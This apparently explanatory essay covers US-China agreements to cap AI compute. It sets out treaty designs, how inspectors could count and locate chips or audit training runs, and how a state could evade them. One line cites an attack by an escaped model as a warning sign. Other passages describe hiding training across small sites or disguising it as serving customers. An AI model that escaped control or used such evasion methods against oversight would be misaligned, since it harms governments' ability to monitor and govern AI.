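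Whether a limit on compute could be described as containment of China depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute and China has one, the ratio Scott Alexander estimated in 2025. If both halved their compute, the United States would still have ten times as much. If they agreed instead that nobody could use more than one unit to train a model, American companies would lose nine-tenths of what they could put into their largest model, while Chinese companies would lose nothing at first. That cap would be hard to describe as containment, although China might still suspect that the inspections were a form of it.

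The Soviet Union rejected inspections as a form of spying for much of the early Cold War, partly because they would have revealed how far behind it was. China could have the same worry about its chip factories. The United States would worry that inspectors might steal model weights. Both would also be wary of giving a rival a list of their most important data centres, since the rival could use it to choose targets for sabotage.

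### Three designs for a deal

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes enforcing a deal by threatening to restrict trade. If one country broke the limit, the other would restrict goods that the violator depends on. Neither has to trust the other, and a government can tighten or relax trade restrictions in stages, which it can't do with a missile strike. Washington can restrict chips, and China can restrict rare earths. China's control of rare earths was important enough in May for Trump to list help with shortages among his achievements.

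The threat works only if the loss outweighs the gain from cheating. In the two-country example with a 2% chance of disaster, a country would get 80 by racing alone and 50 by holding back, so the penalty would have to be at least 30, or at least 60 if the country had an even chance of escaping detection. A government that expected superintelligence to make it permanently dominant might accept almost any loss of trade. The threat is also weaker if the country already faces restrictions for other reasons. Washington and Beijing use trade to bargain over soybeans, fentanyl and much else, so each has less left to withhold over AI, and either could easily mistake a tariff imposed over one issue for punishment over another.

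Shlomit Wagman's design assumes that the United States and China will never trust each other. They would agree on warning signs and on restrictions to apply when the signs appear. For example, they could decide that if AI doubled the speed of AI research, every developer would have to stop using its newest model for that research until auditors had examined it. Settling this in advance would spare both governments from having to negotiate during a crisis.

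It is hard to find a sign that both sides can see. Even with access to Anthropic, METR could estimate the acceleration there only within a wide range. China would have to accept such an estimate from an American organisation, and the United States one from a Chinese laboratory. A more visible sign, such as an attack by an escaped model, would be easier to agree on but might come too late. Each government would also have an incentive to interpret an ambiguous sign in its own favour, because whichever side slowed down first would fall behind.

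Authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, favour parallel safety work, in which each country would test and regulate its own companies for its own reasons and the two could compare methods. This requires the least trust of the three designs, because neither side promises the other anything. It is also closest to what Bessent expected from the dialogue. Parallel work could train the testers and inspectors whom a stricter agreement would need. A rule written in Beijing is also harder to dismiss as containment than one proposed by Washington.

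However, parallel work does not remove the reason to race. Two countries could both have excellent testing laws and still each fear that the other would build superintelligence first. Better safety methods could even make them more willing to try building it. The Carnegie approach is therefore a sensible start, but it is not enough if the aim is a limit.

Salib's and Wagman's designs could be combined, so that each country slows down when Wagman's signs appear and faces Salib's penalties if it does not. Both designs work only if each government finds out in time what the other is doing.

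### What could inspectors count?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements and how states could check compliance. Most proposals of this kind focus on compute because chips are physical objects and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. A check on compute would have four steps.

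Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, which would help inspectors count them. Nearly all of Nvidia's come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, so inspectors could start with its production records and trace each chip to its buyer. To count chips made in China, they would need access to Chinese factories.

Past smuggling shows how large the gaps in a chip count could be. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had taken 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A treaty could improve the count from the day it began, but each side would start with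 chips that the other could not account for.

A computer at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. This would show whether a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to northern China, though it would not identify the building.

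**Looking for undeclared data centres.** An Nvidia H100 chip uses 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of the servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellite images can show the construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and grid records can confirm its power supply. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

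*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one way to check what declared chips are doing. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights during training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run. The inspectors would pick a few segments at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they got the same weights. They would also examine a random sample of chips to check that the developer had not left any work out of the record.

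Random checks can detect even a small amount of forbidden work. If a company secretly used 5% of its computing time for such work, inspectors who examined 60 random slices of that time would have a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden slice (1 − 0.95^60). If it used only 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 slices for the same chance. An automated system could do this many checks, as long as it could recognize a forbidden slice.

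Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If one method failed or a government evaded it, the others might still expose a violation. But many of the devices still need to be built or thoroughly tested, so a treaty signed in early 2027 could not rely on them at first.

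Secrecy complicates every check on what a chip is doing, because developers will not show their code to a rival country and militaries will not show theirs to anyone. One solution is to put the checking equipment in a sealed facility that both countries helped to build. The equipment would repeat the chip's calculations and report only whether they obeyed the rule. Both countries would have to trust that it had no hidden way to steal data or falsify the answer, but that is easier than trusting each other.

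### What could they miss?

A better algorithm is an idea, so a researcher can leave with it without taking any hardware. Inspectors could interview staff or protect those who report violations, but a state that punished informants could keep a small research group quiet for years. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. AI research needs even less specialised equipment than such a programme until someone tests the idea at scale.

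Inspectors could also miss small sites that work together. Researchers have found ways to train one model across several sites with far less communication than ordinary training needs, so a country could split a large project among buildings that each looked unimportant.

Inspectors may find it hardest to judge what a permitted chip is being used for. Ordinary training produces different patterns of calculation from serving customers, so inspectors might tell the two apart without reading any code. But when a developer trains a model by having it attempt tasks, the attempts look just like answers to customers. A model doing AI research also looks like a model writing software for a bank. Randomly sampling a model's work would help only if inspectors could read the samples closely enough to see what the work was for, which would expose customers' secrets along with the developer's.

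A rule on what companies may use their chips for is therefore much harder to check than a cap on total compute.

### How soon must inspectors catch a cheat?

Verification would have to detect a secret project early enough for the other country to respond before the project succeeds. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same principle to nuclear material. It aims to detect within about a month the loss of enough weapons-grade material for a bomb, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, because a country would have to enrich it further before using it in a bomb.

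For AI, the time available depends on how much compute the cheat has hidden and how much it needs. The table assumes H100 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second at best and 40% of that in practice.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months | 8 years |
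| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month | 9.5 months |

A compute cap looks enforceable if a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train. A country with 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years, which would give inspectors plenty of time to find them. With 100,000 chips it would need less than ten months, but it would also have to hide a power supply big enough for a small city.

Progress in algorithms would make a training run easier to hide. At the rate Aguirre cites, training the 10^27 FLOP model would take only about 10^25 FLOP after five years. A site with 1,000 of the same chips could then train it in 9.5 months instead of 79 years, and the country would need to hide only 1.4 megawatts of power use.

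If intelligence agencies had a 10% chance of discovering such a site each month, they would have a 63% chance of finding it within 9.5 months. If the other government then needed three months to confirm the report, confront its rival and impose penalties that had an effect, the agencies would have to find the site in the first 6.5 months, and the chance of that is 50%. Trade restrictions might take longer than three months to have much effect. A penalty that starts automatically would save time, but it would punish an innocent country if the report were wrong.

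Recursive self-improvement could further shorten the time a secret project needs. A project that started with a stolen frontier model would not have to train its own and could use its hidden chips for research from the first day. Protecting model weights from theft is therefore part of verification, even though most companies treat it as commercial security.

Governments can respond by lowering the cap or by improving the search for hidden chips. A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does both. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, at about $30,000 each, so the rule would cover university laboratories and small companies as well as frontier developers.

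Such a strict rule would leave anyone who cheated much further from building a dangerous model and give inspectors more time to find the violation. But training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times the proposed maximum computing power, so companies could not replace the models they sell now with new ones trained on a similar scale. How much a limit restricts companies therefore depends partly on how good verification is. If inspectors could reliably find a hidden site with 1,000 chips, governments could set the cap far higher and leave companies much more to compete over.
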